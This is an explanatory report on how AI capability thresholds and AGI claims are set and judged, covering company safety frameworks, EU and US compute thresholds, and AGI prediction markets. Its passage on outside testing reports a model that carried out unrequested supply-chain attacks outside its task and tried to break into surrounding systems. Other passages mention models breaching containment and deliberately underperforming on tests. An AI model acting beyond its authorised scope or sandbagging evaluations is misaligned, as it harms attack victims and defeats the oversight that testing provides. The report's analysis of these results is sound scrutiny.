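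The non-profit SecureBio also tested Astra, which scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded on it. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, Astra gave the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit, though SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the method would work in practice. On another test, about human pathogens, Astra scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone still has to judge what these mixed results imply about Astra's ability to help make a new weapon.

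### Measuring AI that does AI research

Safety frameworks also cover models' ability to speed up AI research, because faster development could leave people too little time to test each model's successors. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measures of how much AI was speeding up that research.

On 6 September, OpenAI declared, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman had set September 2026 as the target date almost a year earlier. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention. This is consistent with calling it an intern, since interns also need help, but it makes "automated"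 sound too strong.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning it directs the work while people supervise. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development, which is the company's capability threshold for AI research. The baseline is progress from 2018 to 2024. In April, the company clarified that it meant twice the progress in overall AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers.

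| Measure | What it counts | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Ability to do set tasks that take a skilled person a few days | Reached on 6 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's index | Share of research work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Anthropic's threshold | A sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress | Not reached | Anthropic |

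These results give very different impressions of the same few months. Read on its own, OpenAI's declaration suggests that a milestone has been passed. The index suggests that AI is rapidly taking over research, while Anthropic's threshold suggests that nothing decisive has happened yet.

All three can be right. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74% as long, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to instantly do work that used to take half of researchers' time. But Claude may also help with work that people lead. If that help made the other 74% go 1.6 times as fast, the overall pace would more than double (1.6/0.74 is about 2.16). The index alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic is near its threshold.

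Faster research doesn't necessarily speed up progress equally either, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and computing power, doubling labour with the same number of chips raises the pace by only about 41%. Anthropic's clarification matters because a company that doubled its labour this way would already have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading.

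Companies also set their thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, so a company that had tripled its pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not that part of OpenAI's. Both measures detect the change late. If a doubled pace has to last six months before it counts as sustained, a company will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace before anyone can declare the threshold crossed. OpenAI calls its pace measure a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with an earlier sign, a superhuman AI researcher, though that would be harder to define and test.

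### The company can change the rule

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, objects that "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI." The objection applies to the other developers too. The company that profits from a model writes the threshold, can rewrite it later, runs the tests and announces the result. It also controls the staff who do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

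Companies have often changed their rules around the time those rules began to matter. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the testing interval to six months. It said the delay allowed better testing and that longer intervals would prevent rushed work. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

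OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. The first framework had set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. After the change, no level of persuasiveness counted as crossing a threshold. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and said it would handle the problem through other policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

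The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In 2024, Anthropic had reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, a model that passed a threshold could be deployed only with the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 ended the promise to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

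The timing of Anthropic's new policy invites suspicion because the company replaced a threshold it was close to with one that seemed further away. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published the new policy, in which the AI research threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress.

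This sequence doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid the old threshold. A comprehensive rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have obliged Anthropic to report on the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, but it had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day.

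Developers defend their right to change the rules by pointing out that the science of testing is young, and there is good evidence that it is. The tests OpenAI had used for the High cyber threshold became too easy to be useful, and Anthropic gave up a planned safety margin because it couldn't predict capabilities precisely enough. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. It also argued that if one careful company paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

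Competition is a serious reason for a company not to promise to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why the company should be the only judge of its own models. An outside judge could find that a model had crossed a threshold and leave the company to decide whether to pause. OpenAI's framework partly separates the decision about a model's rating from the decision about how to respond. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards without having to change its model's rating. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

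Developers can also reply that they sometimes publish findings against their own interests. Even the Michael Dukakis Institute says OpenAI "disclosed unusually well" in Astra's case. I think this counts in OpenAI's favour, but it would count for more if the declaration had stopped the release and if a Critical rating didn't also advertise how powerful a product is.

OpenAI is also planning to change its framework. In 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have already reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as a future step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the document dates from 2023. Rewriting it is sensible, but the company will set the next thresholds already knowing what its models can do.

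### What outsiders can and cannot overrule

OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for their opinion. The results become part of the evidence, but the chief executive decides. For example, Irregular could report that Astra had failed against fully hardened targets, but it could not raise or lower the rating.

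The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but has no legal power to block a release. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, The Next Web reported the institute's results from testing a pre-release version of the model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and run the model in a full simulation. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

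The institute's results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But the institute counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as how often it tries. To take invented rates, if Sol attempted an attack in 63% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those attempts, while Astra attempted one in 40% and succeeded in 73% of them, the results would match the institute's figures exactly, even though Astra attempted fewer attacks. Completed attacks are still the more important measure for anyone worried about the damage. On 9 September, before the institute's report, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

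METR can check a company's reasoning as well as its models. In 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the arguments. After the Hugging Face incident, it investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved and published its findings in August 2026. METR's measurements of task length can inform a company's decision, but it can't order a company to change a rating or delay a release. It also relies on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records.

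Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see more than a tester who gets a nearly finished model for a short time. They might notice a missing test or an awkward result before the company writes its report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to accepting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. An embedded evaluator who thinks a model is Critical can warn the chief executive but can't overrule the decision, unless the company also gives evaluators a vote.

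## How do laws set thresholds, and who applies them?

Legislators have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue, rather than by what the model can do. A law can therefore apply to a developer before anyone knows how capable its model is, and regardless of how the company's chief executive interprets the test results.

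Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and impose their full set of duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Why legislators count operations

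The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that it was not feasible to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, because models and their uses vary too much. The guidelines instead use training compute, which combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability.

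Compute is also known early, because developers reserve their chips before training starts. Officials can therefore hear about a model before it exists, whereas a test of ability can only be run once there is a model to test. A test score, unlike the number of operations used in training, also depends on the harness, the number of attempts and whether the model deliberately underperforms.

Revenue thresholds instead spare small companies from rules they could not afford to follow. Accountants already check revenue, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is.

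The Commission also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. Under its guideline, a model counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model's actual capabilities override this guideline. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech meets the guideline but is not general-purpose, because it can do just one kind of task.

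### Working out a model's compute

For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

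| Model, trained on 15 trillion tokens | Estimated operations | EU line, 10^25 | California and New York line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

The smaller model would cross the EU line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead.

Developers can also calculate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of chips by the time used, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. In its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second but achieves half that speed. At this rate, 10,000 chips would need about 85 days to train the larger model. An inspector who doubted the developer's figure could compare it with records of the chips and their running time.

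The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may in fact have used 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold. Neither model in the table is close enough to the threshold for this to matter.

### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classifies it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

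The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep counting, because any later training of the model by the same company adds to the total.

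A developer can contest the classification in its notification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model will be much less capable than the leading models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that even a model with strong safeguards poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

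This resembles the precautionary designations that OpenAI has made, with the difference that an official decides whether the developer's evidence is good enough.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
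- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there can use it
- the number of registered end users.

For models that run AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. Annex XIII sets no threshold for either and has no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions about the same model. The developer of a model designated on these criteria can ask the Commission for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

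If a developer crosses the compute threshold and doesn't report it, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company, and the duties apply from the day the model met the condition. The published terms of OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft had no such remedy.

The procedure works less well for a model that matches the most capable models but was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. In principle, the Act covers such a model because of its capabilities. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators, only training compute triggers the duty to notify, so officials would have to find the model themselves.

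### The scientific panel

A panel of outside experts can help officials find such models. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. They include Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition of AGI, and Miles Brundage, who, with Gary Marcus, set ten tasks for AI. The Commission publishes the members' names and declarations of interest, which OpenAI and Microsoft never did for their AGI panel.

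Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the support of a simple majority of members, or at least 31 of the 60. An alert allows the Commission to investigate, but the Commission makes any designation itself. The panel can send an alert without being asked by a company or an official, a power that outside testers lack under the companies' own frameworks.

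### What the EU has done so far

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Bengio also supported revising it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens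 of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about safety, security and outside evaluations, and the Commission did not name their recipients. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the developer's tests.

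The panel met on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no qualified alert or designation, and there is no public record of a successful challenge by a developer.

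The absence of designations is weak evidence about how well the system works. The largest developers' newest models are presumably far above 10^25 operations, so the Commission doesn't need to designate them. A better test would be a capable model just below the threshold, or a developer that contested its classification.

### California and New York

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only very large and expensive models. He objected partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but requires less of developers. As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

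| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | More than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Who applies it | The developer notifies and the Commission decides | The developer, and the attorney general can sue | The developer, with a new state office and the attorney general overseeing it |
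| Main consequences | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and on incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's duties would apply to the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, but neither state's would, regardless of its developer's revenue. If a start-up earning $100 million a year trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, California would require it to publish information about the model and report critical incidents, but not to publish a safety framework.

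Neither state has a procedure like the EU's for applying the rules to a model below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. This makes the rules more predictable for developers but slower to correct.

SB 53 lets large AI developers set their own capability thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. Each large developer, defined by compute and revenue, must write a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's abilities could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, so the commitments in it are no longer purely voluntary. The developer can still change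 them if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### Outside verifiers and a voluntary accord

Two California bills introduced in 2025 would give outsiders a larger role. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The more modest AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before certain audits and let people report misconduct by auditors.

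SB 813 provides for an outside certifier whose decisions have legal effect, which the companies' frameworks lack. However, if developers can choose among several certifiers and pay for the service, a lenient certifier will attract more business than a strict one. The attorney general would need to withdraw approval from certifiers that passed unsafe models, perhaps before any accident revealed the problem. AB 1405 would make auditors easier to identify and complain about, but enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor can tell whether a model is dangerous.

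At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these reported terms specifies when a system counts as superintelligent, so an auditor could check whether the controls exist but not whether a system has reached superintelligence. The companies can meet all three commitments without settling that question, because the commitments apply to them regardless of what their models can do.

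### Where compute misleads

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose the threshold is set at 10^25 operations, when that is both the compute needed for a given ability and the size of the largest training run. If the compute needed halves every year and the largest run triples, then after two years a developer can reproduce the ability with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and the largest run uses 9 × 10^25. The threshold now misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover, and it includes models trained with as little as a ninth of the largest run's compute.

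People who agree that the threshold is outdated can therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it. It should rise if the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, as the EU's definition of "high impact capabilities" suggests. It should fall if the law is meant to address a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, because that help is no less dangerous when a stronger model appears. The French and German case for a higher threshold is reasonable under the EU's wording, but it does not address the concern about a fixed danger.

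Training compute also leaves out the computation a model performs while people use it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games at higher reasoning effort, with no change in its training. A law based only on training can't distinguish between two reasoning-effort settings, even if only one is dangerous.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, causes a further problem. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, but it does count the compute used to generate private training text, including text the developer throws away.

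Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations and brings the smaller model's total to 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of what the larger model generates, that model must generate 20 trillion tokens to supply the 2 trillion. The total then rises to 2.3 × 10^25, well above the threshold. If someone else had already published those 2 trillion tokens, the developer would not count the operations used to generate them, and the total would be 6.3 × 10^24.

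The Commission leaves out published text because developers may be unable to tell it from other public material. But this means two identical models can fall on different sides of the threshold because their training text came from different sources, so compute is hard to dispute only after everyone has accepted the rules for counting it.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to update the threshold regularly, but a single threshold cannot both rise to keep pace with the leading models and fall as dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop. Basing it on revenue doesn't solve this either, since small and large companies alike can train dangerous or harmless models.

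Legislators could instead cover distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule closes part of the gap, but it is harder to enforce than a count of the developer's own computing operations, because a company could collect another model's answers through ordinary accounts and deny it.

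The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that accompany the law, describe the compute figure as an initial threshold that the European Commission should adjust and supplement with benchmarks and indicators of capability. Benchmarks would help account for efficient training, distillation and computation at the time of use, because they measure what the finished system can do. They would also bring back problems that a compute threshold avoids, such as leaked test questions and models that deliberately underperform.

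Compute thresholds and capability tests are most useful in sequence. Notifying officials takes a developer little effort, so a low compute threshold is reasonable if crossing it only means that officials learn about the model and can ask for tests. Evaluations and security are expensive, so there is reason to base those duties on test results where good tests exist. The EU currently applies the notification, evaluation and security duties at the same compute threshold and leaves the developer to argue for an exemption. This is a cautious choice while capability tests are poor, but a low threshold then imposes expensive duties on developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

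## How do forecasting questions and bets settle whether AGI has arrived?

Forecasting questions and bets on whether AGI has arrived are settled by testing a system on agreed tasks, waiting for a company to announce AGI, or asking judges. Legislators can regulate powerful AI without defining AGI, but people who bet on it need resolution criteria, the written rules that determine who wins. Someone who forecasts "AGI by 2030" is predicting that these criteria will be met by 2030. The criteria may be met without AGI, or remain unmet after AGI has arrived.

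### Four tasks for one system

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defined AGI by four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. The site has since renamed the target "weakly general AI". A separate Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", sets harder tasks that at least some people can complete. Manifold, another forecasting site, copied that question and its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

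| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and others |
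| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
| Play or assembly | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

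A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers interpret using common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", they have to work out that "it" means the trophy.

Both questions require a single unified system. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out a bundle of specialist programs, so nobody can combine one model's exam score with another's game record. The boundary is less clear for a product that sends each request to whichever model suits it, because it could explain its exam answers and still consist of several models.

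The Turing test is probably the hardest of the four tasks for weakly general AI because it is the only adversarial one, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023). The last Loebner contest was in 2019, so Metaculus's administrators had to decide what sort of test a chatbot would have had to pass to win the silver award. They noted that past judges had asked chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the criterion meant an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

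On that reading, GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't count, because the interrogators were not experts and mostly made small talk. The word "reliably" is also ambiguous, because the criteria don't specify how many times a system has to pass.

According to one 2026 claim, AI had already met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI. Even if that is true, the forecasting question stays open until a single system meets all four.

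The original wording of the SAT task allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A later copy of the criteria omits this condition, which a model trained on much of the internet would almost certainly fail. A system that could pass the Montezuma's Revenge task might never take it, because AI companies have little to gain from publishing a result on a 1980s video game under a 100-hour limit.

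Instead of demonstrating its system, a developer can make a "confident credible statement" that the system meets the criteria. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that "we're there" would not be enough, because he gave an opinion about AGI without mentioning any of these tasks.

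The question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was still open on Metaculus's list of 26 July 2026. When it resolves, the official date will be the day somebody first publicly described the successful system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later. Forecasters seem to have taken this into account. On 17 November 2025, they gave a 25% chance of a date before 12 December, less than four weeks away, most likely because many of them suspected a qualifying system already existed.

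Between that November and the following July, the median forecast date slipped by about nine months, to August 2028, although AI models improved a great deal. A delay in running the tests and ruling on the results can make the forecast date later even while the technology advances.

### A model car and a committee

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system depends heavily on robotics. A language model could outperform every office worker and still not resolve the question, because it also has to control a machine that can assemble the Ferrari. Metaculus accepts a single demonstration, so the robot doesn't have to be reliable.

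A system that makes no mistakes could still fail the knowledge criterion. If the answer key for one subject is wrong on 30% of the questions, a system that answers them all correctly will score 70%, below the 75% minimum.

In the question on weakly general AI, the committee only settles disputes. In the question on the first general AI system, a committee vote is one of three ways to resolve the question, along with a full demonstration and a statement by the developer. Two of the committee's three members could therefore decide that a system meets the criteria, even if it has never demonstrated them all and its developer hasn't claimed that it meets them. The question's author sits on the committee and picks the other two members.

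This flexibility is useful when a test becomes obsolete or nobody runs it, but it means forecasters have to predict the committee's judgement as well as the system's abilities.

The probability on either question is the chance that one system will manage all four tasks and that somebody will establish this under the rules. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of managing each task by a given date. The chance that it manages all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, if the tasks are independent, and 80% if success at one always comes with success at the others. A forecaster therefore has to consider how closely progress in conversation is linked to progress in robotics, a link that someone interested only in office work could ignore.

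### Waiting for an announcement

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 12 cents corresponds roughly to a 12% chance. Polymarket and Kalshi, which The Information calls the two biggest prediction markets, ask whether a company will announce AGI, so they don't have to define it.

According to Struct, a site that tracks trades, Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by the end of 2026. The main evidence is official information from OpenAI, but traders can also rely on "a consensus of credible reporting".

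Kalshi's rule for OpenAI is shorter. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI* gives the condition as "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI", with OpenAI as the only source. Kalshi's contract on any company has much stricter wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI*, the company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and calling its system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" does not qualify.

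| Contract | Who can confirm the announcement | Prices before GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI, its representative or a consensus of credible reporting | About 12% to 13% before 2027 (June 2026) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
| Kalshi, any company | The company, its US regulatory filings or a list of news outlets | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 (June 2026) |

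The any-company contract was more expensive partly because many companies can trigger it. A company qualifies if its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile. A minor company looking for publicity could therefore trigger a payout even if nobody believed its announcement.

### Did Brockman announce AGI?

Brockman's remarks at Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 came close to meeting these conditions. He gave his personal view that AGI had arrived and, according to Fortune, said it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. But when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he did not say yes, according to Siegler.

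Brockman's statement fairly clearly doesn't satisfy Kalshi's any-company rule, because he gave a personal opinion and never explicitly stated that OpenAI had achieved AGI. "AGI era" isn't on the list of excluded phrases, but it is just as indirect as those listed.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI would also probably resolve to no, because the only source it accepts is OpenAI, and Brockman did not present his view as the company's position. But the short rule doesn't specify whether a remark by OpenAI's president at the company's own press briefing counts as an announcement by OpenAI.

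Polymarket's contract is the hardest to apply. Brockman surely spoke as an official representative of OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he told reporters Astra qualified as AGI. But he left the decision to his audience, and journalists disagreed about what he had announced. Gizmodo described OpenAI as "not quite declaring AGI", while Axios reported that Astra could eventually be seen as AGI's arrival. "No" is the better reading, but someone who had bet on "yes" could argue for the other.

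Under the any-company rule, a company must announce its own achievement. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that "we've achieved AGI", but "we" could have meant Nvidia or the whole industry. In September he announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model, which was not Nvidia's own achievement.

Polymarket's contract seems to have stayed open after the launch. On 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still advertised odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. It is unclear how far the price had moved, and no formal dispute over Brockman's words is publicly known. Polymarket had used the same wording for a 2025 contract, whose last recorded trades priced "no" at 99.9 cents.

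### What the price of an announcement includes

Prices in these markets partly reflect traders' guesses about how an ambiguous announcement will be interpreted. *When prediction markets fail* describes several disputes over such interpretations. Its publisher, a16z crypto, is a venture capital firm that invests in the technology behind some of these markets.

The most relevant dispute concerned Venezuela's presidential election, on which people had traded more than $6 million in contracts. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. "Official information" pointed to a Maduro victory, and "a consensus of credible reporting" pointed to an opposition victory. Polymarket's AGI contract relies on the same two kinds of evidence but gives priority to official information.

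Traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The BBC and other outlets described his outfit as a suit, and the market initially resolved to "yes". But holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote on disputed results, challenged the decision, and it changed to "no". People will have at least as much trouble agreeing on what counts as AGI.

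Suppose traders see a 5% chance that OpenAI will make a clear announcement and a 30% chance that it will make only an ambiguous one, which the market would accept a quarter of the time. The contract is then worth

0.05 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.125,

or 12.5 cents. A contract with a 12.5% chance of a clear announcement and no chance of an ambiguous one is worth the same. The price alone can't show which of these traders expect.

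The Polymarket price also came from a small market. By June 2026, 504 traders had traded a total of $78,000 on the contract. The largest of 25 trades over about six days was worth $104, so one person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price.

Another weakness is that the company controls the result, so someone at OpenAI who knows what the president plans to say could bet on it. Kalshi bans anyone with material non-public information from trading on its any-company contract, and The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. These rules are hard to enforce when a few words at a press briefing can decide the outcome.

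The price of a bet that a company will announce AGI estimates the chance of an announcement that meets the bet's terms, and that chance can change when the technology doesn't. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft ended the arrangement under which declaring AGI could stop some of OpenAI's payments. This removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI, but it also removed the risk of an argument with its largest backer. The change may have made an announcement more or less likely without changing OpenAI's models. A company could also build AGI and not announce it, perhaps to avoid regulation, in which case the bet would never pay out.

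### A majority of experts

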